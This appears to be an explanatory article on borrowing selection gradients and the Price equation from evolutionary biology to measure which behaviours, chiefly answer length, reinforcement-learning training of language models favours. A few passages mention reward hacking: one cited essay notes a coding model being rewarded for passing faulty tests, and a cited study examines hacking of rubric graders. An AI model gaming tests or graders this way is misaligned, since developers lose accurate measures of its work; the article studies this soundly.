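# Using selection gradients from evolutionary biology to detect which behaviours AI training favours

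## What selection gradients are and why apply them to a training run

A selection gradient is a number that describes how natural selection acts on one measurable feature of an organism, such as the depth of a bird's beak. To calculate it, evolutionary biologists measure the feature in many individuals, record which survived or how many young each one left, and work out how steeply success rises or falls with the feature. The same calculation suits reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model writes many answers, a scoring rule rates them, and the kinds of answer that score well become more common.

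Answer length is a good test case. A model's answers often grow longer during training and then level off. This may be because training favours a middling length, so that shorter and longer answers both score worse, or because answers hit a size limit or learning slowed overall. A graph of average length would look the same under any of these explanations.

### Why do the answers stop growing?

Researchers disagree about why reasoning length levels off during training. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, Gan, Hao and Liu (2025) interpret the levelling-off as a sign that the model has found the best length. They argue that the model fails to reach the solution if its reasoning is too short and picks up on accidental details of the question if it is too long, so training settles in between. When they trained models with five different algorithms, all five led to a similar final length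 for a given model and task. They conclude that the length depends on the task and the model rather than the algorithm.

In *Ring-Zero*, an account of training a trillion-parameter model, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that answers kept getting longer even on simple questions that the model already got right at the first attempt. When they raised the maximum length from 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 32,000, the average answer became nearly twice as long, for a marginal gain in reward. A plateau in answer length might therefore reflect only the limit set for the run. In tests on a smaller model, changing the training formula to divide each answer's contribution by its length kept answers from growing at all, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the final length doesn't depend on the algorithm.

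A best answer length can also exist without training settling on it. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained many versions of the same models with weaker or stronger penalties on long answers. In many of their comparisons, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the best penalised version of one model answered 24.7% of questions correctly using about 6,600 tokens, while the version with no penalty used over 12,000 tokens and answered 19.5% correctly. Because each length comes from a separately trained model, these comparisons show which model does best, but not whether medium-length answers earn the most reward within a single model.

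A similar caution applies to *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a study of models that judge computer code. Under a constant length penalty, average reward peaked at 0.777 when the median answer was 17,200 tokens long, then fell to 0.755 at 12,900. But answer length changed as training progressed, so length alone may not explain the difference in reward. Without any length control, the share of aborted attempts rose from 13.6% to 26.6% as answers lengthened, nearly all because time ran out, so a long answer could fail for reasons unrelated to its content.

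Answers also do not always get longer during training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) contrasts the well-known report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose answers lengthened steadily, with runs on two other models whose median answer length fell.

### Traits, fitness and kinds of selection

Biologists have a vocabulary for this sort of question. A *trait* is any measurable property of an individual: body weight, wing shape, the date on which a bird lays. *Fitness* is how much an individual contributes to the next generation. Field workers rarely see the whole of it, so they often settle for a piece, such as surviving a storm or finding a mate. *Relative fitness*, written w, compares the individual with its population:

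w = individual's fitness ÷ mean fitness of the population

A fly that leaves 30 offspring when the average is 20 has a relative fitness of 1.5, and one that leaves none has a relative fitness of zero.

Selection is *directional* when fitness rises or falls steadily with the trait. During the 1977 drought on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, heavier finches with deeper beaks survived better because they could crack the large seeds that remained. Selection is *stabilizing* when fitness is highest at an intermediate value. In laboratory fruit flies, for example, flies whose wing shape differs from the average in any direction leave fewer offspring. Selection is *disruptive* when fitness is higher at both extremes than in the middle. In the black-bellied seedcracker, an African finch, birds with small or large bills survive better than those with bills in between.

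Directional selection shifts the whole distribution of a trait and stabilizing selection reduces its extremes, but the two can occur together when a fitness curve both rises and bends. Phillips and Arnold (1989) point out that biologists have not agreed on what to call this. Older writers classed such a curve as purely directional, while from 1983 it came to be classed as a combination of directional and stabilizing selection. The distinction matters for answer length because, if answers are still too short but approaching the best length, selection will favour longer ones and the fitness curve will already be bending.

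### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Training of this kind repeats a short cycle, which starts with a *prompt*. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), for example, one prompt given to a small model is the multiple-choice question "What is (36 + 22) × 6?", with four options. The model writes several answers, or *rollouts*, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A scoring rule then gives each rollout a *reward*, which in this example depends on whether the chosen option is correct.

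Suppose three of a prompt's eight rollouts are correct and earn one point each, while the others earn zero. The average reward is then 0.375. A method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each rollout's reward with the average for its prompt to get the rollout's *advantage*, which is positive for the three correct rollouts and negative for the other five. If all eight had been correct, every advantage would be zero and the model would have learned nothing from that prompt.

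In the next step, the *update*, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The cycle then repeats with new prompts. Soubki and colleagues used 16 questions per update, eight rollouts per question and 100 updates per run; commercial runs are far larger. The program occasionally saves a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, and researchers can later compare any two checkpoints.

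Training resembles natural selection in that rollouts vary, some do better than others, and the model's later output contains more of what did well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* centres on this process, arguing that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever internal patterns lead to rewarded behaviour, whether or not the developers wanted them. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests is also rewarded for passing faulty ones. The essay adds that many current models probably finish training without learning certain ways of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never happened to try them and selection can only act on variation that exists.

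The resemblance is also imperfect, because a rollout has no offspring and an update can change the probability of answers the model never wrote during training.

### Why a graph of averages is not enough

Scoring a behaviour at every checkpoint to see whether its average goes up is the method most likely to mislead us about what training favours, even though it is the obvious one.

A behaviour's average can rise because the behaviour is correlated with something else that selection favours. CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits*, a supplement to an evolution textbook, illustrates this with body size and tail length. If larger animals survive better and also have longer tails, the survivors will have longer tails even if tail length doesn't affect survival. In a real case, the Daphne finches' average beak length increased in the drought along with their weight and beak depth, but when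 biologists held the other traits constant, they found no evidence that selection had acted on beak length.

Soubki and colleagues call the equivalent in language models a *hitchhiking* trait. They compare it to what happened with the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

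Answer length may increase during training only because it accompanies something else that is rewarded. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines training in which a grader checks each answer against a list of requirements. Over the run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, while the model met more and more of the requirements that something be *present*. Across 4,000 measurements, length correlated strongly with meeting those requirements and had essentially no relation to meeting requirements that something be *absent*. The natural reading is that training rewarded content and answers grew longer as a result. The paper reports this as a correlation and does not establish the cause, which a curve of average length could not have established either.

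A flat average doesn't mean that selection is absent. Stabilizing selection keeps removing both extremes of a trait's range, and the average can stay the same because those losses balance. Brändén and De Lisle (2026), in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, looked for this in fruit flies, whose wings have changed very little across a whole family of species despite plenty of genetic variation. They put single flies in competition for mates and scored 91,632 offspring. They found no significant selection on wing shape in any one direction, but flies far from the average shape left fewer offspring, and this effect was much stronger in males.

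Even then, wing shape itself probably did not determine fitness. Brändén and De Lisle think that the genes behind odd wings also affect other traits, and that fitness depends on those traits. Part of their evidence is that 29 flies with missing wing veins, a far cruder defect, did no worse than normal flies. So a trait can appear to be under stabilizing selection, as well as directional selection, only because it is correlated with another trait that affects fitness. A peak in fitness at some middling answer length would therefore not prove that the reward depended on length.

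An average that stays flat can have other explanations. *Phenotypic stasis with genetic divergence* notes that theory also predicts no change when opposing kinds of selection cancel out over the period. In a training run, hard problems might favour longer answers while easy ones favour shorter answers, leaving the average length unchanged. There may also be no selection left, because all rollouts on a given prompt now earn the same reward.

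### Where the measure came from

Until the early 1980s, biologists mostly estimated selection one trait at a time, which cannot separate a favoured trait from others correlated with it. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) addressed this problem by using multiple regression to estimate each trait's effect on relative fitness while holding the other measured traits constant. It also showed how to estimate stabilizing and disruptive selection.

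They also wanted to answer a criticism of their field. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, a review of the method's first forty years, recalls that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had recently accused biologists of inventing stories about what each trait was for. Lande and Arnold replied that biologists could measure selection, and worked through two examples. They used an old set of house sparrows, some dead and some alive, that Hermon Bumpus had collected after a winter storm, and a set of bugs that Arnold had gathered after a storm on the shore of Lake Michigan.

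Selection gradients can detect effects that a comparison of averages misses. The surviving bugs did not have a larger thorax on average, yet the gradient for thorax size was 0.58, which is strongly positive. The gradient for wing length was −0.74. Bugs with a large thorax tended to have long wings, which made them more likely to die in the storm, and this hid the benefit of the large thorax. A gradient of 0.58 means that relative fitness rises by 58 percentage points for each standard deviation of the trait. This common unit let researchers compare different traits across species, such as a bug's thorax and a sparrow's body size, and hundreds of field studies followed. When other researchers pooled the published gradients, the average strength was 0.16. After allowing for sampling error, it may be as low as 0.05, though Svensson still counts 0.05 as strong selection.

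For training runs, the most useful part of this legacy is Lande and Arnold's insistence on separating selection from inheritance. Selection acts on traits within a generation, whatever their genetic basis, and working out what the next generation inherits requires other data. Because measuring selection doesn't require genetic data, we can apply the method to training runs, which have no genes.

The method's limitations also apply to training runs. The regression can only hold constant what somebody measured, so critics in 1987 urged biologists to treat every gradient as a provisional hypothesis until an experiment confirmed it. In an experiment on long-tailed widowbirds, Malte Andersson shortened some males' tails, lengthened others with glue, and found that males with lengthened tails had more mating success. Svensson takes this as confirmation that the tail itself matters. Soubki and colleagues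 use the same bird to illustrate a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it, on the grounds that an artificially long tail does not bring more surviving descendants. The readings differ because Svensson's measure of fitness is mating success and theirs is surviving descendants.

Alan Grafen objected in 1988 that the method detects selection in progress, while most biologists want to know whether a trait is well adapted. Svensson answers that the two overlap, because any claim that a population is at the best value for a trait implies that stabilizing selection is keeping it there now. Similarly, in the dispute over answer length, if training has settled on the best length, shorter and longer rollouts should do worse.

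Svensson writes that after forty years, biologists still haven't settled how common stabilizing selection is compared with disruptive selection. For language models, Soubki and colleagues have tested the linear covariance, which closely tracked changes in the average level of several traits in small models. The quadratic regression, which would test whether training favours intermediate levels of a trait, is still a proposal, but researchers can examine its parts separately.

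## How biologists estimate directional and stabilizing selection

The calculation starts from a table with one row for each individual, a column for fitness and a column for each trait. Lande and Arnold's bugs are a convenient example because there were so few of them. The collection held 94 bugs, 39 alive and 55 dead, each measured on the head, thorax, wing and scutellum (a triangular plate on the back). Holsinger (2017) reproduces the results in *Selection on multiple characters*.

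### Putting fitness and traits on common scales

Fitness in this example is survival, so a live bug scores 1 and a dead one scores 0. Since 39 of the 94 bugs survived, mean fitness is about 0.41. Dividing every score by the mean gives each survivor a relative fitness of 2.41 and each dead bug 0. Relative fitness averages 1 in any population, so biologists can compare selection through survival with selection through other measures, such as number of young.

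The traits also need a common scale. For each one, subtract the population mean and divide by the standard deviation:

z = (measurement − mean) ÷ standard deviation

A bug with z = 1 for thorax size has a thorax one standard deviation larger than average. Standardizing the trait this way only changes the units. The gradient for thorax size was 11.6 in the original units, and multiplying it by the standard deviation of 0.049 gives 0.57, which matches the published standardized gradient of 0.58 apart from rounding.

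Because a standardized gradient depends on the trait's standard deviation, it can differ between two populations just because one of them varies less. Some biologists divide by the trait's mean instead, which produces quite different numbers. *Introduction to Multivariate Quantitative Genetics* (Sztepanacz, 2025) gives median gradients for natural selection of 0.15 from a survey that used standard deviations and 0.54 from one that used means. It is hard to tell whether a gradient is large without knowing which unit the researchers chose.

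### The selection differential

The next step is to find how far selection moved the average of each trait. To get the average after selection, weight each individual by its relative fitness. For survival, this is just the average among the survivors, because dead individuals have a weight of zero. If fitness is the number of young, a parent of ten counts ten times as much as a parent of one. The selection differential is the difference between the two averages:

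S = mean of (w × z) − mean of z = Cov(w, z)

The second equality holds because a covariance is the mean of the product minus the product of the means, and the mean of w is 1. Geyer (2015) stresses in *Stat 8931 (Aster Models) Lecture Slides Deck 5* that the equality therefore fails for raw fitness, which is one reason to divide fitness by its mean first.

For the bugs, S was −0.06 standard deviations for thorax size and −0.43 for wing length. So on average, the survivors' thoraxes were barely smaller than those of the whole collection, but their wings were clearly shorter.

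### Separating direct from indirect selection

S combines the effect of a trait on fitness with the effects of every other trait that is correlated with it. For two standardized traits with a correlation of r, Sztepanacz writes the combination as a pair of equations:

S₁ = β₁ + rβ₂
S₂ = rβ₁ + β₂

Each S is the trait's own gradient plus a share of the other trait's gradient, and the share is larger when the correlation is stronger. We can measure S₁, S₂ and r, so we can solve for the gradients:

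β₁ = (S₁ − rS₂) ÷ (1 − r²)

The correlation between thorax size and wing length was 0.71. Combining this with the two selection differentials gives a gradient of 0.49 for the thorax and −0.78 for the wing, so analysing just these two traits is enough to show the benefit of a larger thorax, which its differential hid.

With more traits, the same idea needs a matrix. Let P be the table of covariances between traits, with each trait's variance on the diagonal. (For standardized traits, P is the table of correlations.) Then S = Pβ, and inverting the matrix gives the gradients:

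β = P⁻¹S

An ordinary multiple regression of relative fitness on the traits gives the same answer. The regression fits w = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … and chooses the slopes that make the average squared error as small as possible. At that point the remaining error has no covariance with any trait, because otherwise a change in some slope would reduce it further. All of the covariance between fitness and a given trait must then come from the fitted part, so that for trait i

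Sᵢ = β₁Pᵢ₁ + β₂Pᵢ₂ + … + βₙPᵢₙ

This is S = Pβ written out one row at a time. Any statistics program will run the regression, so nobody needs to invert P by hand.

With all four of the bugs' traits in the regression, the results were as follows.

| Trait | Selection differential (S) | Selection gradient (β) ± standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head | −0.11 | −0.03 ± 0.17 |
| Thorax | −0.06 | 0.58 ± 0.19 |
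| Scutellum | −0.28 | −0.17 ± 0.15 |
| Wing | −0.43 | −0.74 ± 0.18 |

We can calculate the thorax's selection differential from the last column. The thorax's own gradient contributes 0.58. The wing contributes its gradient times its correlation with the thorax, −0.74 × 0.71 = −0.53. The scutellum contributes −0.10 and the head −0.02. The total is −0.07, which differs from the measured −0.06 only because of rounding.

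The scutellum is the reverse case. Survivors had significantly smaller ones, but its gradient is little larger than its standard error. Most of the difference could have come from the wings, which contribute 0.62 × −0.74, or −0.46, to the scutellum's differential. (The thorax contributes 0.34 in the other direction.)

Adding the head and scutellum to the regression also changed the gradient for thorax from 0.49 to 0.58 and the gradient for wing from −0.78 to −0.74. These changes are small, but a gradient always depends on which other traits are in the regression. Geyer thinks that data of this kind cannot really disentangle correlated traits, but that β "does do the best job that can be done".

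Selection gradients are harder to estimate when traits are strongly correlated. In the two-trait formula, the denominator 1 − r² shrinks towards zero as r approaches 1, so small errors in S become large errors in β. At a correlation of 0.95, the division magnifies them about tenfold. Biologists have often responded by dropping some of the traits, but the gradients for the remaining traits can then include the effects of selection on the dropped ones, which the regression was meant to separate out.

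Sztepanacz describes an alternative that adds a penalty to the regression to shrink the gradients towards zero. In simulations by Sztepanacz and David Houle, this gave better estimates of the total strength of selection but not of its direction, meaning the relative sizes and signs of the gradients. The estimates also depend on which penalty is used. For flowering time in *Arabidopsis*, a small plant, ordinary regression gave a gradient of −0.30, while one penalty gave −0.14 and another −0.37.

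### Adding curvature

A straight line can't show that fitness peaks in the middle. To allow for this, Lande and Arnold added squared terms. For a single trait the equation is

w = α + βz + ½γz² + ε

where α is the intercept and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. If γ is negative, the curve bends downwards, as it does under stabilizing selection. If γ is positive, it bends upwards, as it does under disruptive selection. For any number of traits, the compact form is

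w = α + βᵀz + ½zᵀγz + ε

Here z is the list of an individual's trait values, β is the list of directional gradients, and γ has become a square table with one row and one column per trait. With two traits, the equation expands to

w = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + ½γ₁₁z₁² + ½γ₂₂z₂² + γ₁₂z₁z₂ + ε

The diagonal entries, γ₁₁ and γ₂₂, are the curvatures for each trait on its own. The off-diagonal entry, γ₁₂, measures *correlational selection*, in which the best value of one trait depends on the value of the other. When γ₁₂ is positive, selection favours individuals that are high in both traits or low in both. When it is negative, selection favours individuals that are high in one and low in the other. Sztepanacz gives the example of a field study of garter snakes that found correlational selection on colour pattern and antipredator behaviour. The cross-term has no ½ because it appears twice in the matrix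 product, as γ₁₂ and γ₂₁.

The number of coefficients grows faster than the number of traits. Four traits need four slopes, four squared terms and six cross-terms, which makes 14 coefficients. Ten traits need 65, and estimating that many takes a lot of data.

### A missing factor of two

The ½ has caused a surprising amount of trouble. Statistics programs fit the equation without it:

w = a + bz + qz² + error

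The two equations describe the same curve, so γ equals 2q. A researcher who reports q as γ understates the strength of stabilizing or disruptive selection by half. The slopes and the cross-terms need no correction.

Stinchcombe, Agrawal and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating Nonlinear Selection Gradients Using Quadratic Regression Coefficients*, explain that the two equations are equally correct. Lande and Arnold included the ½ so that γ would equal the curvature, meaning the rate at which the slope changes. The slope of qz² is 2qz, which changes by 2q for each unit of z. Lande and Arnold doubled the coefficient when they analysed Bumpus's sparrows but did not say so.

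To find out how common the mistake was, Stinchcombe and colleagues checked all 33 papers in the journal *Evolution* from 2002 to 2007 that reported these gradients. Only one stated that it had doubled the coefficient. The team wrote to the other 32 papers' first authors, promising confidentiality, and all of them replied. In total, 25 papers had reported the undoubled coefficient, seven had doubled it, and one author couldn't say for certain. Excluding the uncertain case, the error rate was 78%.

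Correcting the 673 published estimates showed that the error had led biologists to underestimate the typical strength of this kind of selection by 25–40%. The correction did not change which results were statistically significant, because doubling a coefficient also doubles its standard error. It also did not change how common stabilizing selection appeared relative to disruptive selection, because doubling an estimate does not change its sign. Just under 52% of the estimates were negative.

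With two traits, the mistake can change the apparent shape of the surface as well as its steepness. In an example from the same paper, there is no directional selection, and the program returns −0.10 for each squared trait and −0.15 for their product. For an individual one standard deviation above average in one trait and one below in the other, the squared terms lower fitness by 0.20 and the cross-term raises it by 0.15, so it does slightly worse than average. But if a researcher treats −0.10 as γ and puts it back into the equation with the ½, the squared terms lower its fitness by only 0.10, and it seems to do slightly better than average. The mistake makes a peak look like a saddle, which falls away in some directions and rises in others.

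### What normally distributed traits make possible

β and γ are coefficients in an equation that biologists choose to fit, and the real relationship between a trait and fitness may be neither a line nor a parabola. Lande and Arnold proved that the coefficients still have a clear meaning if the traits follow a multivariate normal distribution, in which each trait and every weighted sum of the traits has a bell-shaped distribution.

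Under that condition, β is the average slope of the fitness surface and γ is its average curvature. Phenotypic Evolution, Arnold's website, illustrates this with a population whose fitness curve is bell-shaped. The curve peaks at zero and has a width of 1, and the trait has a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 1. The slope is positive for individuals below the peak and negative for those above it. More of the population is below the peak, so the average slope across individuals is positive, with β = 0.25. The average curvature across individuals is γ = −0.44.

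The proof for β relies on a property of the normal distribution. If a trait is normally distributed, the average slope of any reasonably smooth function of it equals the function's covariance with the trait divided by the trait's variance. A regression slope is also a covariance divided by a variance, so it equals the average slope. Statisticians call the property of the normal distribution Stein's lemma, after a 1981 paper by Charles Stein, and Geyer notes that Lande and Arnold came up with it independently.

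Normality has a second benefit, which is that β comes out the same whether or not the regression includes the squared terms. To see why, consider what happens without it. For one standardized trait, the quadratic regression gives

β (from the quadratic fit) = S − ½γ × skewness

where skewness is the average of z³. A symmetrical distribution has a skewness of zero, so the extra term vanishes. A distribution with a long right-hand tail has a positive skewness. Suppose that S is 0.10, the fitted γ is −0.20 and the skewness is 2. The linear coefficient in the quadratic fit is then 0.30, three times the selection differential, even though there is only one trait and no indirect selection to remove.

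Biologists can handle skewed traits by fitting two regressions. They take β from the one with only linear terms, and γ from the one that also includes squared terms and cross-terms. The linear-only β always equals P⁻¹S, whatever the shape of the distribution, so it still separates direct from indirect changes in a trait's average. Lande and Arnold wrote that this use of β did not require normal traits or a linear relationship. But when traits are skewed, β can no longer be interpreted as the average slope of the fitness surface.

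γ has no equally simple remedy. Geyer shows that its fitted value equals the average curvature only if the traits match the normal distribution in some detail, including in how often extreme values occur, and he doesn't expect real data to do so. With skewed traits, γ is only the curvature of the best-fitting parabola. Researchers can transform a single trait to make it nearly normal, for instance by replacing each value with the one that has the same rank in a normal distribution. But transforming each trait separately doesn't guarantee that several traits will be *jointly* normal. After the transformation, γ also describes curvature on the new scale, which may differ from curvature on the original one.

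Subtracting the mean from each trait before squaring it is also important. Otherwise, the linear coefficient in the quadratic fit is the slope at a trait value of zero, which may be far outside the data, as a body weight of zero would be.

### When fitness is survival or a count

None of these results requires fitness to be normally distributed. Ordinary regression gives a valid β even when, as with the bugs, every fitness value is either 0 or 2.41. The standard errors are less trustworthy because the usual formulas assume that the errors are normal and equally spread at every trait value, whereas fitness is never negative, often includes many zeros, and tends to vary more where its average is higher. Geyer calls the resulting significance tests "bogus" and points out that Lande and Arnold used them anyway, as did most later studies. The standard errors in the table of bugs are therefore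 approximate.

One solution is to keep the ordinary regression but get the standard errors by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many random samples from the data, with replacement, and measuring how much the estimates vary between them. Another is to fit a model designed for the kind of fitness being measured and convert its coefficients into selection gradients.

For survival, or any other outcome with two possibilities, the usual choice is *logistic regression*. It fits an S-shaped curve for the probability of surviving, p, which can never go below 0 or above 1. Its coefficients are on a scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of surviving), so they are not selection gradients. Fredric Janzen and Hal Stern published a conversion in 1998. The slope of the logistic curve at any point is the coefficient b times p(1 − p), which is greatest when survival is a coin toss and close to zero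 when it is nearly certain either way. Averaging that slope over all the individuals and dividing by mean fitness gives

β = b × mean of p(1 − p) ÷ proportion surviving

for a trait measured in standard deviations.

Iowa State University's *Logistic Regression Analysis of Selection and Estimation of Selection Gradients* applies this to nine body measurements of the 87 male sparrows in Bumpus's collection, of which 51 survived. Dividing the mean of p(1 − p), 0.121, by the proportion surviving, 0.586, gives 0.206, the factor that converts each standardized coefficient into a gradient. The coefficient of −2.43 for total length becomes a gradient of −0.50, and the coefficient of −1.22 for weight becomes −0.25. Longer and heavier males were less likely to survive, other things being equal. The guide also recommends checking that the program is modelling survival and not death, since the wrong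 choice would reverse every sign.

Janzen and Stern's method estimates only β. To estimate γ, researchers can add squared terms to the logistic model, average the curvature of the fitted curve over the individuals, and divide by mean fitness. Morrissey and Sakrejda extended the method in 2013 to estimate γ and handle other shapes of fitness curve.

When fitness is a count, such as the number of young, a *log-linear model* is often a better fit. It assumes that the logarithm of expected fitness depends on the traits, so predicted fitness is always positive. For one trait, with a squared term, the model is

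expected fitness = exp(a + bz + ½gz²)

Morrissey and Goudie (2022), in *Analytical results for directional and quadratic selection gradients for log‐linear models*, worked out exact conversions for this model. If the trait is normal and standardized, they come to

β = b ÷ (1 − g)
γ = β² + g ÷ (1 − g)

The formulas require g to be less than 1, which rules out curves that bend upwards too sharply. Without the squared term, g is zero and β equals b. If the program fits a coefficient to z² without the ½, g is again twice that coefficient.

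Morrissey and Goudie simulated populations of 200 individuals, 1,000 times for each set of conditions, to compare the log-linear model with ordinary regression. Both gave nearly unbiased gradients except when the fitness curve was very strongly curved. The log-linear model was more precise, but the data were simulated from a log-linear model, which gave it an advantage. Based on these results, they expect ordinary regression to be misleading only rarely, and bootstrapping improved its standard errors. Ordinary regression is a sensible default, with the log-linear or logistic version as a check.

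The average curvature, γ, can be close to zero even when fitness peaks within the range of the data. Morrissey and Goudie analysed the birth weights of female Soay sheep on the Scottish island of St Kilda, measuring fitness as the number of lambs each had in her lifetime. The average coefficients were b = 1.07 and g = −0.72. These convert to a β of 0.62, so selection strongly favoured heavier lambs, and to a γ of about −0.03. (The full model, which let selection vary from year to year, put the average γ at 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.21.) These estimates give no evidence of stabilizing selection on average. Yet the curve with those coefficients has a peak about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean birth weight. It bends upwards over much of the population and downwards among the heaviest lambs, and the two nearly cancel. A negative γ doesn't guarantee a peak within the data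 either, so biologists need a separate test to find an intermediate optimum.

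## Choosing the individuals and the fitness measure in a training run

To turn data from a training run into a table like the one for Lande and Arnold's bugs, we have to decide what to put in the rows and how to measure fitness.

### Rollouts, checkpoints or whole runs

An individual could be a rollout sampled from one checkpoint, a checkpoint from one run, or a whole run from a set of runs that differ only in their random seeds.

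Rollouts are the best choice of individuals because they compete with one another. At any point in training, the model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability, and these probabilities add up to 1, so an update can only make some answers more probable by making others less probable. Rollouts also take little compute to generate, so a researcher can sample hundreds or thousands from one checkpoint.

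Regressing benchmark score on average answer length across checkpoints gives a trend, not a selection gradient. Most developers already have both numbers for each checkpoint, but checkpoints do not compete, since each replaces the previous one however well it scored. They are also few, and each is a slightly altered copy of the one before, so there are even fewer independent observations than checkpoints. If score and length both rise during a run for unrelated reasons, the regression will still give a steep positive slope.

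Separate training runs are independent, but selection acts on them only if a developer keeps the best and discards the rest. Fitness would then measure the developer's choice between finished models, not what the reward favours during training. Few developers could also afford enough runs for a regression.

Psychologists have had a similar disagreement about animals. Borgstede (2024), in *Behavioral selection in structured populations*, says that Baum treated behaviours as the units that reinforcement selects. Borgstede objects that behaviours don't reproduce or die, so their fitness is hard to define, and treats the individual animal as the unit instead. A rollout doesn't reproduce either, but the model gives it an exact probability before and after each update, and the ratio of the two can serve as its fitness.

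### The Price equation for training

Soubki and colleagues use this ratio to derive an equation for how the average of any trait changes. Let p(y) be the probability of a prompt and answer y before the update, and p′(y) the probability afterwards. The probability ratio is

ω(y) = p′(y) ÷ p(y)

An answer with ω = 1.2 has become 20% more probable. Multiplying each old probability by its ω gives the new probabilities, which add up to 1, so the average of ω weighted by the old probabilities is always 1. This makes ω a relative fitness as biologists define it.

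Now let z be an answer's trait score at the old checkpoint, and z + Δz its score at the new one. We can calculate the new average from the old population by weighting each answer by ω:

new mean − old mean = E[ω(z + Δz)] − E[z]

where E is an average over the old population. Because E[ω] = 1, we can replace E[z] with E[ω]E[z]. The terms without Δz then become a covariance, which leaves

change in mean = Cov(ω, z) + E[ωΔz]

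This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. The covariance is the selection term and E[ωΔz] is the transmission term.

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has three possible answers, of 100, 200 and 300 tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An update changes these probabilities to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the ratios ω of new to old probability are 0.8, 1.33 and 1. The average length rises from 170 to 180 tokens. The average of ω × length under the old probabilities is also 180, and subtracting 170 gives a covariance between ω and length of 10 tokens, which equals the change in average length.

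The transmission term is zero here because the same answer has the same number of tokens whichever checkpoint produced it. It is also zero for any other score that depends only on the text. The selection differential is therefore the whole change for text, whereas in animals it is only part of the change from one generation to the next, because offspring differ from their parents.

Traits inside the model are different because an update can change how the model represents the same text. In one run, Soubki and colleagues tracked a pattern of internal activity over three updates. Selection contributed +0.097 to the change in its average, but the transmission term contributed −0.143, so the average fell.

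The equation holds for any update, good or bad, because it follows from the definitions. Soubki and colleagues describe it as accounting, not as a way to forecast training. If an estimate of Cov(ω, z) doesn't match the measured change in a text trait, there is an error in the sampling or the scoring.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, takes the same equation much further. Frank writes the selection term as a covariance matrix multiplied by partial regression slopes, which is the S = Pβ of Lande and Arnold. Adding a term for bias (such as momentum carried over from earlier steps) and one for noise gives

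change = Mf + b + ξ

where M is the covariance matrix or another way of rescaling distances, f is the set of slopes, b is the bias and ξ is the noise. Frank shows that natural selection, ordinary gradient descent and Adam, a popular training algorithm, all fit this form. When a whole population narrows to a single point, the regression slopes become the gradients that engineers use to train neural networks.

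Both versions apply to a language model. The training algorithm adjusts one set of internal numbers, which changes the probabilities of a whole population of answers, and selection gradients describe the answers. Frank presents the law as a way of dividing up change rather than an empirical hypothesis, so it justifies borrowing the biologists' regression but cannot predict which behaviours a particular run will favour.

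### Measuring fitness after the update

To calculate ω, a researcher samples answers from the earlier checkpoint and runs the same tokens through both checkpoints. Each checkpoint gives every token a probability. Adding up the logarithms gives the log-probability of the whole answer, and

ω = exp(later log-probability − earlier log-probability)

This captures everything the update did, whatever the reasons, and requires no knowledge of the reward.

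Recalculating both log-probabilities with the same program is safer than reusing the ones recorded during generation, because the model that writes the rollouts may differ from the one in training. *PipelineRL* (2025) lists several reasons for this, including out-of-date weights, lower numerical precision and different programs for generation and training. Soubki and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 1 and never excluded unlikely tokens, so that the probabilities they calculated were the ones used to generate the answers.

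Long answers are a bigger problem. The ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, and *VESPO* (2026) points out that its variance grows exponentially with length. A few answers can then have enormous ratios while most have ratios near zero. The usual way to measure the damage is the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (sum of ω)² ÷ sum of ω²

*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains that the effective sample size is close to the real sample size when the ratios are similar, but far smaller when a few ratios dominate.

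Suppose each token's log ratio independently follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. For 56-token answers, the maximum length in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the effective sample size is about 87% of the actual sample size. For 1,000 tokens it is 8%, and for 5,000 tokens, a length that reasoning models' answers often exceed, it is less than one in 100,000.

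Distance between checkpoints has a similar effect. When Soubki and colleagues compared adjacent checkpoints, samples of 512 answers had effective sizes of 369 to 485. In a related experiment, they compared the starting model with the checkpoint three updates later, and the effective sizes were between 6 and 12. The average of ω, which should be 1, was 0.26 in one run. Near the end of training, when the model was changing more slowly, the effective size was still about 300 after a gap of two updates, so the number of updates matters less than how far the model has moved.

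Even the ratios for single tokens can become unreliable. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured these ratios as a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, drifted away from the version that had generated its rollouts. By step 11, the effective sample size had fallen below half the actual sample size. At that point the average log-ratio was −0.15 per token, which would add up to −15 over 100 tokens, or a ratio of about three in ten million.

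Some training methods keep their updates stable by averaging the log-ratio over the tokens instead of adding it up. *VESPO* notes that this can give the same weight to two answers of different lengths whose true ratios are very different, which would be a serious error in a study of answer length. Capping extreme ratios also introduces bias, and long answers are the most likely to reach the cap.

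### Predicting fitness from the advantage

The advantage avoids these problems because the training program calculates it for every rollout before the update. How well it measures fitness depends on how the update uses it.

In an idealized update, the answer is simple. Suppose that the new probabilities maximize the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the old ones:

average reward − τ × KL(new, old)

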